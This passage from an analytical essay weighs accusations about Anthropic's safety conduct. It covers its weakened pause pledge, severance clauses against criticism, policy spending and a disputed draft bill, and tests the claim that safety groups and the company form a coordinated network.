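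The statement's website names about 90 signatories, none of whom gives METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Redwood Research or MATS as an affiliation. The need for access may have made staff at these organizations cautious. The evaluators among them may also have wanted to stay neutral, because readers would doubt an assessment of Anthropic by someone who had already signed a statement calling it unsafe. Some staff may have disagreed with the statement, not been asked to sign, or been among the hundreds who signed later. METR, at least, had contradicted Anthropic about a risk threshold earlier that month.

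A lab that punished its evaluators could also hurt its own safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic even though the index gave Anthropic the best overall grade, only a C+.

#### Anthropic's defence

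Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply to the statement by early December, but it had already defended some of the conduct in question. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer in February that the company had hoped its promise to pause would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had happened. He argued that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, it would lose its credibility on risk and its ability to study the most advanced models. The company still promises to keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

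Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepted the logic but found the change disquieting, because Anthropic had effectively admitted that voluntary commitments don't work. The signatories are therefore right that Anthropic weakened its pledges. Their claim that it did so "quietly" is harder to defend, because Kaplan gave an interview about the change and Karnofsky published an explanation, though the news came out in a week when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was getting most of the attention.

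#### Criticism by lab employees

People who work for a lab have more to lose than outside signatories, and some speak publicly only when they leave. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

Labs have sometimes tried to prevent such criticism. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed clauses against criticising the company, and that it backed down only after OpenAI was criticised for a similar practice. Carlsmith also criticised these agreements. A contract like this is much better evidence of suppressed criticism than a missing signature, because its purpose is to keep people quiet, though nobody can count the criticisms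 it prevented.

Employees can also disagree with their bosses through political donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who defended states' right to pass AI safety laws. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top-donating employees nevertheless gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. At Anthropic, workers and executives supported the same side, so their donations are weaker evidence of whether staff would defy the company.

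### The charge that safety groups and Anthropic are one network

Some critics on the right make almost the opposite accusation, that safety groups and Anthropic work together to exaggerate the dangers of AI and win regulation that suits them. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a self-reinforcing system in which labs commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, and philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover them. In this account, the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators and regulators.

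Anthropic spends heavily on policy. It gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, and another $20 million in July. The $40 million total is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to pay out in its 2025 round. Anthropic (2026) describes the group as nonpartisan and says that it can use the gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. Even with this restriction, the gifts can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

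Anthropic's policy proposals would constrain Anthropic too, but they could be sincere and still help its business. It wants governments to require independent evaluation of labs' models, verify labs' safety claims, fine labs that break the rules and be able to block the release of very dangerous models. Anthropic is worth over a trillion dollars and could afford to comply more easily than a new competitor could. It also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and action against distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival's outputs. Both would hamper its Chinese competitors.

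The Foundation's evidence for a coordinated network is mostly affiliations. Its strongest point is that investors in the labs also support the institutions that assess them, as Tallinn, for example, supports METR. Bak-Coleman traces similar links, including the career of Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight. But Bak-Coleman's doubts about public trust require much less proof than the Foundation's claim of coordination.

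Other parts of the Foundation's case are weaker. Its main example of someone moving from policing speech to AI, Aviv Ovadya, advised an OpenAI grant programme in 2023, which has little to do with Anthropic or METR. The Foundation also objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, but this has no obvious bearing on how METR tests a model. It complains that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the US government, but if anything, public money makes RAND less dependent on the labs.

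A dispute over legislation in October 2026 suggests that safety groups and Anthropic were not coordinating closely. Somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, and several safety advocates were furious. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, publicly asked why anyone should trust the company. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a report of the exchange, in which Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had always pursued a "race to the top", raising standards by building AI responsibly at the frontier.

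Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz found this explanation unsatisfactory (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). He argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. This episode supports the charge that Anthropic seeks rules that suit it, but is hard to reconcile with the idea that the safety movement seeks such rules on Anthropic's behalf.

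Anthropic has also had little success winning over the Trump administration. In February 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary set a deadline for it to give way, and officials considered ending all its government contracts. This doesn't disprove the charge, since a company can try to influence regulators and fail, but it suggests that any network has limited power over the federal government.

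A milder version of the charge is more convincing. People who share funders and assumptions may favour standards that suit closed labs such as Anthropic, even if nobody coordinates them. Mistral, the French company that came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, complained that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral argued that it is also risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else. Mistral has an obvious interest in this argument, but an index that gives a lot of credit for controlling access to a model will tend to favour closed labs regardless of who funds it.

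It is true that Tallinn invested in Anthropic and supported METR, whether or not a rival lab paid for the Foundation's article. One could object that companies opposed to regulation pay for such attacks, and the industry does spend money on AI politics. A political fund backed by Meta spent $1.36 million in Texas in early 2026, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that conservative influencers had been paid to post against a data centre bill. But neither case shows who paid for the Foundation's article.

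Both accusations could also be partly true. A safety group might exaggerate the danger of AI in general, because alarm attracts donations, and still judge Anthropic leniently, because its staff have friends there. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk but not about the warning threshold, which is some evidence against both tendencies. A better test would be to compare how METR and other groups judge similar failures at Anthropic, OpenAI and a lab with which they have no ties.
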